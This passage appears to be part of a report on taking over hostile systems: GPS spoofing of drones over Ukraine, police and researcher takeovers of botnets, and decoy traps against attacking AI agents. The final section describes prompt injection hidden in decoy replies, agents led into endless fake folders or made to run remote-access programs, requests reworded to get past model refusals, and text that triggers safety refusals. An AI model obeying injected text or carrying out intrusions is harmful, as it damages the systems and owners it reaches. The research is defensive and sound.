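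John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, told Vakulina that so many drones went to Belarus because a spoofer moves the false position gradually. A sudden reversal would be easy to notice, so the drones veer to one side instead of turning back to Russia. This is diversion in the strict sense, because Ukraine influenced the drones' direction but there is no sign that it chose where they came down. One crashed in the Belarusian town of Kalinkavichy in October 2024. Russian spoofing has also sent Ukrainian drones towards Finland and the Baltic states, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland*.

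False signals also reach receivers that the defender isn't targeting. Ukrainians found their phones showing them in Russia or Belarus, and the General Staff warned that phone clocks might be wrong during air alerts. A receiver calculates its position and the time from the same equations, so false signals can make both wrong.

By late 2026, drones that could guide themselves were getting through the electronic interference over Kyiv and hitting the city practically at random. The capital has two electronic "domes", one against satellite guidance and one against radio control, said Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. On 2 December 2026 a drone struck the historic centre near the National Opera and damaged the German embassy, during attacks that killed at least nine people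 across the capital. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. The interference may well have saved the power station or barracks that a drone was meant to hit, but in a city of millions a drone that misses its target still hits something else.

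Outside the capital, the results look better. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports that an officer of Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade showed reporters maps on which Russian drones began to fly around his position after his unit installed a jammer there. A detour uses fuel and shortens a drone's reach. The officer also mentions spoofing, but he means sending false commands over the radio link. For a time, this made some drones disconnect from their operators and fall.

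### Navigation that is harder to mislead

**Authenticated signals** are the most direct defence against forgery. Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, adds a digital signature to the data the satellites broadcast, so a receiver can check that the data came from Galileo. It became operational on 24 July 2025 and is free to use. Many existing receivers need only new software, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2025).

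The service does not protect the range measurement itself, because a receiver computes its range from a signal's arrival time and the signature covers only the data the signal carries. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says that the service reduces the impact of spoofing but does not prevent it. A second Galileo service will authenticate the ranging signal. Its operators began internal tests in December 2025 and planned for all the satellites to encrypt the signal it relies on by the end of 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025).

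So far, OSNMA is used mainly in lorries. Since December 2025, every newly registered lorry and bus in the EU must have a tachograph (a device that records driving times) that checks Galileo's signatures. Catalano (2026), in *OSNMA success stories and new support tools*, a presentation for the EU's space agency, counted more than 20 receiver models with the service in February 2026. For drones, the presentation gives only a forecast that the service could reach 70% of receivers in the EU. It lists energy use as the main obstacle, along with a slower first position fix and the restriction to Galileo. The operators plan to add authentication for GPS data. In 2012, Humphreys and his colleagues had asked the United States to build authentication into its own civil signals.

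Authentication protects hostile drones as well as friendly ones. The keys for checking the signatures are public, so the maker of an attack drone can use them too.

**Checking where signals come from** can reveal false ones, because real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a single transmitter on a hill sends all its signals from one direction. A receiver with several antennas can detect this, but the extra hardware adds cost and weight, which matter on a small drone. Researchers are now trying to have groups of drones share this check. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) uses the fact that a nearby transmitter lies in a different direction from each drone in a swarm, while a satellite is so distant that its direction is nearly the same from all of them.

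Nobody seems to have published how many drones make such checks. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* lists cheap authentication for consumer drones and cooperative detection by swarms as priorities for future research, which suggests that few ordinary drones have either. It also finds that machine-learning detectors lack realistic training data and strain the small computers on board. Russia fits some Shaheds with a jam-resistant receiver called Kometa-M, but in 2024 Hardie thought spoofing was subtle enough to get past it.

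**Inertial navigation** uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure how the drone moves, and a computer adds up those movements from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam or forge it from a distance by radio, but small errors build up. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. Shaheds carry an inertial system as a backup, and StrategyPage's *The Russian October Air Campaign In Ukraine* (2026) describes it as unjammable but less accurate than satellite navigation. It can also help to expose spoofing, because a sudden jump in the satellite position will not match the motion the drone has measured, though a slow drift in that position is harder to catch.

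**Visual navigation** compares what the drone's camera sees with stored pictures of the ground, which can correct the errors that inertial systems build up. Russia has begun to fit this to its version of the Shahed, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). A false satellite signal does not affect the comparison, but fog, darkness or open water can leave the camera with little to match.

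Adoption is therefore uneven. An owner who expects interference, as Russia does, has much more reason to pay for alternatives than the maker of a hobby drone. Like takeover through the radio link, the method is losing effectiveness against the most dangerous drones first. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary".

### Why the usual result is diversion

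When a defender spoofs a drone's position, the drone's route and orders stay the same, but it carries them out using the wrong location. To take control of the drone, the defender has to know its mission well enough to work out which false position will produce the desired movement. The Texas team knew the mission because the drone was theirs, and the Iranian engineer claimed to know that the RQ-170 would fly home. A defender who first sees a drone on radar a few minutes before it arrives can usually only guess its mission.

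The result of spoofing also depends on what the drone is programmed to do at the end of its route. An aircraft will land when it computes that it has reached home, so a defender could in principle capture it intact, but a Shahed dives and explodes when it computes that it has reached its target. Even perfect spoofing would then let Ukraine choose where the warhead explodes without giving it an undamaged drone to examine. Trench Art reports that spoofing has caused some Shaheds to land, but the Air Force's merged totals do not show how often.

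Diverting a drone can still be enough over farmland or the sea, where its exact landing point matters little, and Ukraine can spoof many drones at once without firing a missile at each. Spoofing is riskier near an airport or in central Kyiv because the defender has little control over where the drone comes down.

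## Taking over networks of infected computers

Taking over a botnet can give a defender control of hundreds of thousands of computers at once. Unlike a hostile drone, which belongs to the adversary, nearly all of these computers belong to people who don't know their machines are infected. Researchers and police have taken over many botnets since 2009, and gaining control has often been easier than deciding what a defender may do to a stranger's computer. Some of the botnets were operating again within a year.

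### How a botnet gets its orders

Malware on an infected computer contacts its command server at regular intervals to send any stolen data and fetch instructions. The infected computer normally starts the connection, because home routers and office firewalls block most connections from outside. The malware usually finds the server by a domain name, like a website's, which the internet's address system translates into the server's current numerical address.

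A defender can take over a whole network of infected computers by seizing the server that controls it, or by gaining control of the server's domain name and pointing it at their own server. The infected computers then connect to the defender's server, so the defender never has to break into them. Security specialists call this sinkholing. Police usually need a court order to take a domain name from its holder, but anyone can buy an unregistered one for about ten dollars.

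Someone who receives a botnet's reports may still be unable to give it orders. As with drones, that depends on whether the machines check where a command comes from. Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords, made no such check, so the FBI could stop it in 2011 with a simple command. Many newer botnets required authenticated commands by then, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011).

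Criminals have also made the domain names harder to seize. In some botnets, every infected computer calculates a fresh list of names from the date and tries them in turn, so blocking one name achieves little. A defender who works out the calculation can register the names first, unless there are too many. Later versions of a worm called Conficker generated 50,000 names a day. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues calculated in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* that buying them all, at $5 to $10 each, would have cost between $91 million and $183 million a year.

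A defender who controls the command channel can watch the botnet, order the malware to stop, or remove it from the infected computers.

### Watching

Stone-Gross and his colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chose to watch Torpig, malware that stole bank and credit card details. They noticed that its operators registered most of the calculated domain names only shortly before the infected computers would use them, so the researchers bought three weeks' worth in advance. Reports began arriving in large numbers on 25 January 2009.

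The team lost control after ten days because Torpig's operators had a separate, better protected channel to the same computers through Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig. On 4 February the operators used that channel to send out a new version of Torpig that calculated different domain names.

Each infected computer sent an almost unique identifier, so the team could count computers rather than internet addresses. It found about 182,800 computers behind 1,247,642 addresses. Many providers give customers a new address each time they connect, and one computer appeared under 694 addresses in ten days. Estimates of a botnet's size based on addresses can therefore be several times too high.

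The researchers answered each report with only an acknowledgement. Without a valid answer, the infected computers would have moved on to domain names that the criminals held. The team considered sending an empty list of target banks, which might have stopped some of the theft, but feared unforeseen effects on a critical machine such as a hospital server. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues explain in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (2011) that they rejected an uninstall command for a similar reason.

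Watching a botnet can intrude on victims even though it changes nothing on their computers. The team received nearly 70 gigabytes of data, including the login details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. To study how weak people's passwords were, it ran a cracking program on almost 174,000 of them and recovered more than 40% in 75 minutes. The team encrypted its records and passed information to banks and law enforcement. It sought approval from its university's ethics board only after realising that it was collecting personal data.

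Watching Torpig also left it "virtually unscathed". About 49,000 computers became infected during the ten days, and in November 2009 roughly 50,000 were online at any one time, about as many as when the researchers controlled the botnet. Some victims did benefit, because their banks could secure their accounts.

### Ordering the malware to stop

The US government went further with Coreflood, which had infected some 378,000 computers by 2008, including machines in hospitals and government agencies. In April 2011, prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unknown defendants and won permission to seize 29 domain names, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The court also let the FBI run a substitute server that would send infected computers a command to stop running Coreflood. eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data* reported that the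 FBI did not need the owners' permission and that the Justice Department called the action the first of its kind in the United States.

The command stopped Coreflood only until someone restarted the computer, so the server had to send it again each time. This made the operation laborious, but the FBI could easily reverse it by switching off its own server. According to the US *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the server sent the command only to computers in the United States and collected none of the content stored on them. The FBI therefore learned less about the victims than the Torpig researchers had, and could not say exactly how many there were, although it did more to their computers.

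Sending the stop command only within the United States created a rough experiment. In ten days, the daily number of contacts from infected computers fell by nearly 90% there and by more than 75% abroad. The government said its warnings had also reached more victims at home than overseas, so even the difference between these declines may not be due to the command. Most of the decline probably came from capturing the servers, which stopped Coreflood from updating itself and gave antivirus companies time to learn to recognise its latest version.

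The command had another benefit that this comparison doesn't measure. A hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware had stopped running, staff could investigate and repair the damage without data leaking out in the meantime.

The FBI later removed Coreflood from some computers, but only with written consent. Krebs on Security wrote that by June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 organisations, none of which reported any harm. By then the botnet had shrunk by more than 95%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*.

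The Sality botnet grew out of a computer virus first seen in 2003. Its infected computers passed orders to one another, so it had no central server to seize. Each computer kept a list of others it could contact. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with police in the United States and Europe, replaced the genuine members on those lists with its own machines. More than 15,000 computers lost contact with the operator.

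CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that this was possible because Sality let any machine that answered correctly join the network. But Sality did check digital signatures on the programs it distributed, so CrowdStrike presumably could not have sent out an uninstaller. The operation disabled the network but left the malware on every computer. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes domain seizures that supported the operation. Neither that announcement nor CrowdStrike's account identifies a court order for altering the lists on victims' machines.

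Sality's size is also uncertain. Europol put its peak at up to one million machines and linked more than 11 million addresses to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). As the Torpig case showed, the number of addresses is a poor guide to the number of infected computers.

### Removing it from strangers' computers

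Ten years after Coreflood, police removed the Emotet malware on a far larger scale and without asking the computers' owners. Criminals used Emotet to deliver other malware, including ransomware. In January 2021 investigators from eight countries took control of its servers, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on those servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The US Department of Justice said that investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers over the preceding nine months, more than 45,000 of them in the United States.

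The file cut each computer off from Emotet's operators immediately but did not uninstall the malware until 25 April. By then it was on roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. The delay may have helped owners, since a company with Emotet still on its machines could trace how it got in and what else it had installed.

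The FBI led a similar operation against Qakbot in August 2023. It redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to make infected computers download an uninstaller. The FBI had found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The uninstaller removed Qakbot but not any other malware it had delivered.

The PlugX takeover was smaller and handled more carefully. US prosecutors attributed this version of the malware to hackers working for the Chinese government. The hackers had apparently abandoned one of its command servers, and in September 2023 a French security company, Sekoia, acquired the server's address for $7 and began to receive reports from infected computers around the world. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia saw that using it on other people's computers was legally difficult, so it offered to let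 each country's authorities decide whether to use it in their own territory. The FBI obtained nine successive warrants, the first in August 2024, and in January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

This version of PlugX also spread through USB sticks, so a cleaned computer could be reinfected by an old stick. Sekoia had described a way to clean sticks plugged into an infected computer, but it required sending new code that could have damaged people's files. The US operation used only the self-delete command, which was less thorough but less likely to cause damage.

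The most recent large operation, announced on 12 November 2026, removed the Gootloader malware from web servers. Gootloader's operators hid it on hacked websites that offered fake legal documents, and sold ransomware gangs access to the computers it infected. Police took down 14 servers and 218 domains and cleaned 681 websites, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that over 100 servers were cleaned with court authorisation. The figures probably differ because one server can host many websites.

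Cleaning the websites stops them from infecting more visitors but does not remove the malware from visitors' own computers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 of these since 2018. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, is helping to find and warn their owners. Police now remove malware from websites almost routinely. Five months earlier, they had cleaned 15,000 sites that spread the SocGholish malware (Palmer, 2026, *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang*).

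### Which botnets came back

| Botnet | Strongest action on victims' machines | Legal basis | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpig (2009) | Acknowledging their reports | No court order; the researchers consulted a lawyer | As large as before within nine months |
| Coreflood (2011) | Stopping the malware; removal with consent | Civil court order | No known return |
| Emotet (2021) | Removal | Police powers in several countries, with an FBI warrant application in the US | Returned in November 2021 |
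| Qakbot (2023) | Removal | US warrants | New infection attempts in December 2023 |
| PlugX (2024–25) | Removal | Nine US warrants and a French investigation | Hackers still use other versions |
| Sality (August 2026) | Cutting machines off from the operator | Domain seizures; no published order for the rest | Operator still at large |
| Gootloader (November 2026) | Removal from web servers | US warrants | Too early to say |

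A takeover removes infected computers from a criminal's control, but the criminal still has the source code, the customers and the skill to infect more. Emotet returned when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of Emotet on computers they already controlled. Qakbot's operators started sending infected emails again less than four months after the takeover. Nobody announced arrests with the Qakbot or Sality operations.

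CrowdStrike thinks Sality would be unusually hard to repair. The malware spreads by attaching itself to program files, so a corrected version would have to compete with the old one for the same files. The operator could still write new malware, and Martin (2026) notes in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that it is unclear whether the disruption will prevent this.

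A takeover still has some value even if the botnet later returns. Emotet's operators had to start again without a million computers they had controlled in January, and their customers went ten months without the service. But police should probably expect to repeat such operations. They seized servers used by StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026 and dismantled another 102 in November.

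### Two failures

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. An unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, that entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted them. It then searched for more computers to fix by sending out so many test signals that it overloaded networks. Welchia disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems, and the following month it forced the State Department to shut down its visa-checking system for several hours.

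Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but that was months too late, and the author had no way to stop it sooner. A defender who controls a command server can stop sending commands as soon as something goes wrong, but a worm that spreads on its own keeps going, and its author never learns which computers it has reached.

Microsoft made a different mistake in June 2014, when it cut off legitimate customers of No-IP, a service that gives a home computer or security camera a fixed name even though its internet address keeps changing. Criminals used some of these names for their command servers, and Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains without first hearing from No-IP. Microsoft intended to block the malicious names and pass all other traffic through, but its servers could not handle the load. No-IP said 1.8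 million customers lost their connections. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the domains within days, and accepted in a settlement that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

The damage occurred even though Microsoft had a court order. The judge had heard only from Microsoft, and No-IP, the only party that knew how much traffic its domains carried, learned of the order when it took effect. If Microsoft had asked No-IP to block the malicious names, it might have achieved the same result without harming anyone else.

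### Acting without asking

One argument for cleaning infected computers without consent is that most owners do not know about the infection and are hard to reach. In March 2026 authorities moved against four botnets that had compromised more than three million devices, including cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026). Hardly anyone checks a camera for malware. Another argument is that an infected device harms other people by flooding websites with traffic or giving ransomware gangs a way in. Its owner has also lost control of it to a criminal, so a police command sent through the criminal's channel takes less control from the owner than it would on a healthy machine.

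Coreflood is good evidence that police would remove very little malware if they always had to get the owners' consent first. In about two months, the FBI obtained written consent from 24 organisations, in a botnet of hundreds of thousands of computers. But the difficulty of getting consent is a better argument for stopping malware without it than for deleting malware without it, because a stop command protects other people almost as well and leaves the owner free to decide what happens to the computer next.

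The risk of damage is harder to assess than the official accounts suggest. None of the 24 organisations reported a problem, but there is about a 60% chance that a fault affecting one organisation in fifty would have affected none of them. No serious damage from the Emotet or Qakbot uninstallers has come to light either. That is more reassuring because so many computers were involved, although an owner whose machine crashed that day might never have connected the crash with the police.

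Precedent is a more serious objection, because it would hold even if no command ever damaged a computer. The FBI limited its Coreflood command to the United States in 2011. Ten years later, foreign police ran a file on tens of thousands of American computers with the FBI's cooperation. Any government could cite that example. If Chinese police captured a botnet and ran their own uninstaller on computers in American hospitals, American officials would be unlikely to accept an assurance that it was harmless. Sekoia's approach to PlugX avoids much of this problem, because each country decides what to do about the computers on its own territory.

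Past operations suggest that a defender who acts without consent should use commands that are narrow, tested and easy to undo. The FBI tested the PlugX command before using it and found that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions. It took similar care in January 2024 with hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence had been using, an operation announced in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* (2024). The FBI changed the routers' settings to keep the Russians out, and owners could undo the change by resetting the device. An uninstaller is harder to undo, so it needs more testing.

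A court order is worth having, even though one failed to protect No-IP's customers. To get an order, the defender must write down which machines it will affect and what it will do to them, and a judge can refuse. Since a 2016 change in federal rules, one US judge can authorise a remote search of infected computers across the whole country. This makes such orders much easier to obtain, so it matters more how closely the judge reads the application.

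Owners should also be told about the operation, even if only afterwards. The FBI could not identify most owners of computers infected with Coreflood and PlugX, so it asked internet providers to pass on its warnings. Warning owners is courteous, but it also improves security. Emotet and Qakbot were used largely to deliver other malware, which the police uninstallers left in place, and owners who never hear of the infection have no reason to look for that malware.

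## Turning an attacking AI agent against itself

A company under attack from an AI agent can interfere with the agent by changing what it reads. Since 2024, researchers have built traps that do this, and in their tests the traps have often cut the attack success rate from around 90% to below 20%. Nearly all these traps disable or divert the agent, and only a few let the defender take control of anything. Almost all the evidence comes from test environments, so it is still unclear how well the traps work against real attackers.

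### Why the agent reads what the defender writes

To take over a botnet, police first had to seize a server or a domain name. A defender facing an AI agent can skip that step because the agent relies on information from the defender's own machines. It typically starts with little more than a network address or a stolen access key, and it chooses each next command after reading the results those machines return.

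Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, put this in notation, which in slightly simplified form is:

A(goal, envₜ) → envₜ₊₁

Here A is the agent, the goal is what its operator wants, and envₜ is the state of the target's systems at step t. The agent reads envₜ and takes an action that changes it to envₜ₊₁. The defender adds a function M that alters what the agent reads:

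A(goal, M(envₜ)) → envₜ₊₁

The agent's goal and software stay the same, but it now chooses its actions using information that the defender has edited.

False information can mislead a human attacker as well as an AI agent, but a language model is also open to prompt injection. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that a malicious web server could use its replies to hijack AI tools that look for security flaws. This weakness is a risk for companies that use these tools, but a criminal's agent has it too.

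### Mantis

Pasquini and his colleagues turned the idea into a working system called Mantis, the first full design of its kind. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Reworr and Volkov introduced a similar idea at about the same time, using a decoy server with hidden text that made attacking agents reveal themselves. Mantis is more ambitious because it makes the agent sabotage its own attack.

Mantis adds a decoy to the machine it protects, either a file server that lets anyone log in or a web login page with a well-known flaw. Both weaknesses are common in the public hacking exercises that language models learn from, so agents are likely to try exploiting them early.

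The decoy behaves normally until the agent has exploited it. Mantis then places an instruction in the reply, hidden from any person viewing it on a screen. Waiting gives the defender some evidence of bad intent, since an honest visitor has little reason to break into a login page. The researchers also found agents easier to steer once they had made some progress, because the instruction then looked like the next step of a successful attack.

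Mantis weakens this safeguard when its decoy sends a hidden hint of a vulnerability to every program that connects. If an agent then tests the supposed flaw, the defender has encouraged it to do so, which makes the break-in weaker evidence of why the agent connected.

Mantis can pursue either of two aims after the break-in:

- **Stalling the agent.** Mantis sends the agent into a fake file system that has no end. Each folder it opens contains newly invented folders with names that suggest passwords or backups. A person would soon become suspicious, but none of the tested agents turned back. Long folder listings also raise the attacker's costs, because AI providers charge by the amount of text a model processes.
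- **Striking its host.** Mantis gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender remote access to the computer the agent is working from. The defender could then collect evidence, shut down the attack or go further into the attacker's network. The models often refused openly malicious commands, so the researchers had to make the request less obvious.

The researchers tested Mantis on three very easy machines from HackTheBox, a training site for hackers. Using easy machines made the test harder for the decoys, because an agent could break in within only five or six steps, leaving little time to distract it. The researchers used three publicly available hacking agents. They ran all three on GPT-4o and two of them also on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated each combination of agent, model, machine and trap ten times.

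Without Mantis, the agents broke in in 60% to 100% of runs. With it, they broke in in less than 3%. By a stricter measure, which required the agent both to fail and to take the action Mantis was designed to trigger, Mantis succeeded in about 95.4% of runs. Striking the host worked slightly more often than stalling the agent, since the agent only had to obey once. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent bungled its attack on the fake login page and abandoned it for the machine's real weakness.

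These results are strong, but the models tested are now more than two years old. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) warns that exercises like those used in these tests tend to overstate what hacking agents can do on real systems. They may also overstate how well Mantis works, because a decoy modelled on a training exercise should work best against an agent that learned from such exercises. On two harder machines Mantis misdirected the agent every time, but the agent had failed to break into either of them even without any defence.

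### Planting false information

Mantis waits for an agent to attack a decoy, whereas CHeaT, a tool from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, leaves traps throughout a computer, in file names, logs, web pages and settings. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), which presented CHeaT at the USENIX Security conference, describes six strategies divided into fifteen techniques.

| Strategy | Example | Intended result |
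|---|---|---|
| Mislead the agent about the machine | A fake log entry for an update that fixed every flaw | Stop or delay |
| Draw its attention elsewhere | A false version number that suggests a famous flaw | Stop or delay |
| Set lures made for language models | A password that a model copies differently from a person | Detect |
| Overload or confuse the model | Files that refer to one another in a circle | Stop or delay |
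| Interfere with its role | Text that triggers the model's safety training | Stop |
| Get it to run something | A fake notice recommending a program | Stop, delay or detect |

Only one of the fifteen techniques requires prompt injection. The others mostly rely on lies. Rewording the traps as injected instructions made most of them less effective, often because the model or its provider detected the manipulation.

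The researchers gave one agent a file server on which an enticing folder led down through 250 nested folders. In 20 trials, the agent consistently reached the bottom. In another experiment, three files sent the reader from one to the next in a loop to find a password. An agent using GPT-4o kept following the loop, and began to invent hidden files after three circuits and hidden passwords after eight. A single command that listed more than 2,000 files made every later step of an attack 60 times slower, because the agent kept the list in its history.

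The researchers report that CHeaT protected all eleven of their test machines, but only seven can be used to judge whether its traps prevented a break-in. They ran an agent called PentestGPT, using GPT-4o, three times on each machine without traps and three times with them. It never got into a machine with traps, but it also never got into four of the eleven when they had no traps.

Single traps were less reliable, working between 55% and 68% of the time depending on the model. Even these figures may be too high, because Ayzenshteyn and colleagues counted a trap based on false information as a success once the falsehood appeared in the agent's notes, whether or not the agent later acted on it.

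The team also tested attackers who knew about the traps. Against an uninformed GPT-4o agent, a trap worked 84% of the time. Giving the agent relevant extracts from the paper lowered this only to 78%. A general warning in its instructions lowered it to 1%, but the agent also avoided 94% of harmless material, which would make it useless for hacking. The best compromise combined several detectors, which let traps succeed 14% of the time and rejected a quarter of the harmless material.

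The researchers argue that a defender can overcome even this by planting more traps. If each one works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n traps works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula gives 78% for p = 0.142 and n = 10. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the formula treats each trap as an independent test, and an agent that recognises one false log entry will probably recognise the next. Some models also made better use of the warning than GPT-4o did. Given the same extracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell for traps 49% of the time and wrongly rejected only 8% of harmless material.

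### Making the model refuse

In tests by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, the best AI models took a critical step in an attack within 14 minutes on average, and a decoy gave the defender only about eight minutes' warning. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes how the company then responded by adding text to its decoys that triggers the safety training of any model that reads it. The idea came from criminals, who had planted similar text in malware to stop AI tools from analysing it.

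Which text stops an attacking agent depends on the model it runs on. References to dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models, while mentions of topics that are politically sensitive in China stopped Chinese models accessed through Chinese providers.

Tracebit tested this in July 2026 on a realistic company account in Amazon's cloud, with about 300 resources and ten deliberately planted ways to attack it. Each agent received a low-level access key and orders to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that, in 152 runs with five models, one decoy with trigger text cut the share of runs with any completed attack from 91% to 15%.

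| Model | Measure | No decoy | Decoy with trigger text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gained full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Gained full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed any attack | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Completed any attack | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Completed any attack | 80% | 22% |

No agent completed an attack without setting off the decoy's alarm. This may matter more than the refusals, because the alarm works however the model responds to the text.

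The unprotected account contained no decoys, so some of the difference could come from the decoy itself rather than the text inside it. The decoy alone probably explains little of the effect, because agents in Tracebit's earlier tests did serious damage despite ordinary decoys, but a third group of runs with a plain decoy would have settled the question. *Optional Traps* (2026) makes the related criticism that few studies in the field compare a system that uses deception with an equally secure one that doesn't.

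The results also depend on how the attacker runs the model. In Tracebit's example, DeepSeek's service detected the sensitive content and stopped the run. An attacker who downloads the model and runs it on private hardware would avoid any filter the provider applies, though the model itself might still refuse in some cases.

Tracebit did not test OpenAI's models in July, and it could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the model's safeguards blocked the exercise. It also did not test models stripped of their safety training, and Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* points out that nobody has measured how well those models hack in such a test.

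### Wasting the attacker's time and money

In its next study, in October 2026, Tracebit tested deceptions that did not depend on refusals. It tried nine kinds, separately and together, on seven models. One was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Another locked files behind several layers of encryption that the agent had to crack, and a third offered a recovery service that responded very slowly. Each agent had two hours and nine possible objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining higher privileges.

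Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 completed runs. It excludes runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the AI provider or a technical failure, so these don't inflate the traps' apparent success. The comparison account contained ordinary decoys, which fixes the main flaw of the July study.

With ordinary decoys, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. With all nine traps added, they did so in 13 of 70. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight runs out of ten, Claude Opus in three and GLM 5.3 in two. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, reached none in their 40 runs combined.

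The fake report alone produced most of this effect, cutting successful runs by those four models from 39 out of 40 to two. Some agents accepted its warnings and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. The encryption trap instead slowed GLM, which still reached an objective in every run but took 31 minutes on average rather than four.

Tracebit reports that the traps raised the average model bill for each objective achieved from $1.33 to $31.10, a 23-fold increase. Most of this increase comes from agents achieving fewer objectives, as their spending per run rose only by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. A $31 bill would hardly deter someone who hopes to steal a company's customer records. Tracebit concedes that some attackers have plenty of time and money, and considers it more important to keep them from their goal.

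Delaying the attacker helps the defender more than costing the attacker money. After five minutes, agents facing all nine traps had not reached an objective in any of their 70 runs, while those facing ordinary decoys had reached one in 41 of 71. Astra's average run grew from 9 minutes to 81. That figure includes whatever Astra did after reaching an objective, so it overstates the time available for a security team to intervene.

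Each model had only about ten runs with each combination of traps, so the results for single models are rough. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. If Astra and Opus were equally hard to deceive, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

An attacker can also run the agent more than once. If Opus succeeds in 30% of runs and each run is independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five copies will succeed. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue for planting more traps. The defender's best response is to act on the first alarm before the other copies get through.

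Tracebit has a commercial interest in these techniques because it is adding them to its products, but it has also published results that do not help its case, including Astra's. Others are pursuing similar methods. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes decoys that lure AI attackers into an isolated "shadow" system.

### Whether better models see through the traps

In July Tracebit reported that the strongest attackers were the most susceptible to its trap, but in October it wrote that it had found more capable models harder to deceive. The two findings are compatible because the traps differed. The July text exploited the extensive safety training of Opus and Gemini, while the October traps exploited poor judgement, and a more capable model should have better judgement.

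*Hacking the Hackers*, a 2026 white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 21 AI models with 47 human security testers from an earlier study. The company showed the models 174 samples of the kind of material an attacker collects, such as file listings and web server replies, and asked which lines they would attack. It reports that the models chose the bait 78.5% of the time and the humans 37%.

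The models often wrote in their reasoning that something looked like a trap, but still chose to attack it in 73% of those cases. Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of cases and fell for 73% of the traps. Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model, mentioned traps in 10% of cases and fell for 68%. Across all the models, recognising traps was almost uncorrelated with avoiding them.

However, this was a questionnaire, where a model loses nothing by marking a suspicious line. In a live attack, the same choice could set off an alarm and end the operation, so an agent whose instructions stressed stealth might act on its suspicions more often. There is good evidence that instructions matter. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that AI attackers correctly identified common open-source decoy systems in 19% of cases, and in 97% when their instructions included advice on detecting deception. The models and the rest of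 the set-up were the same.

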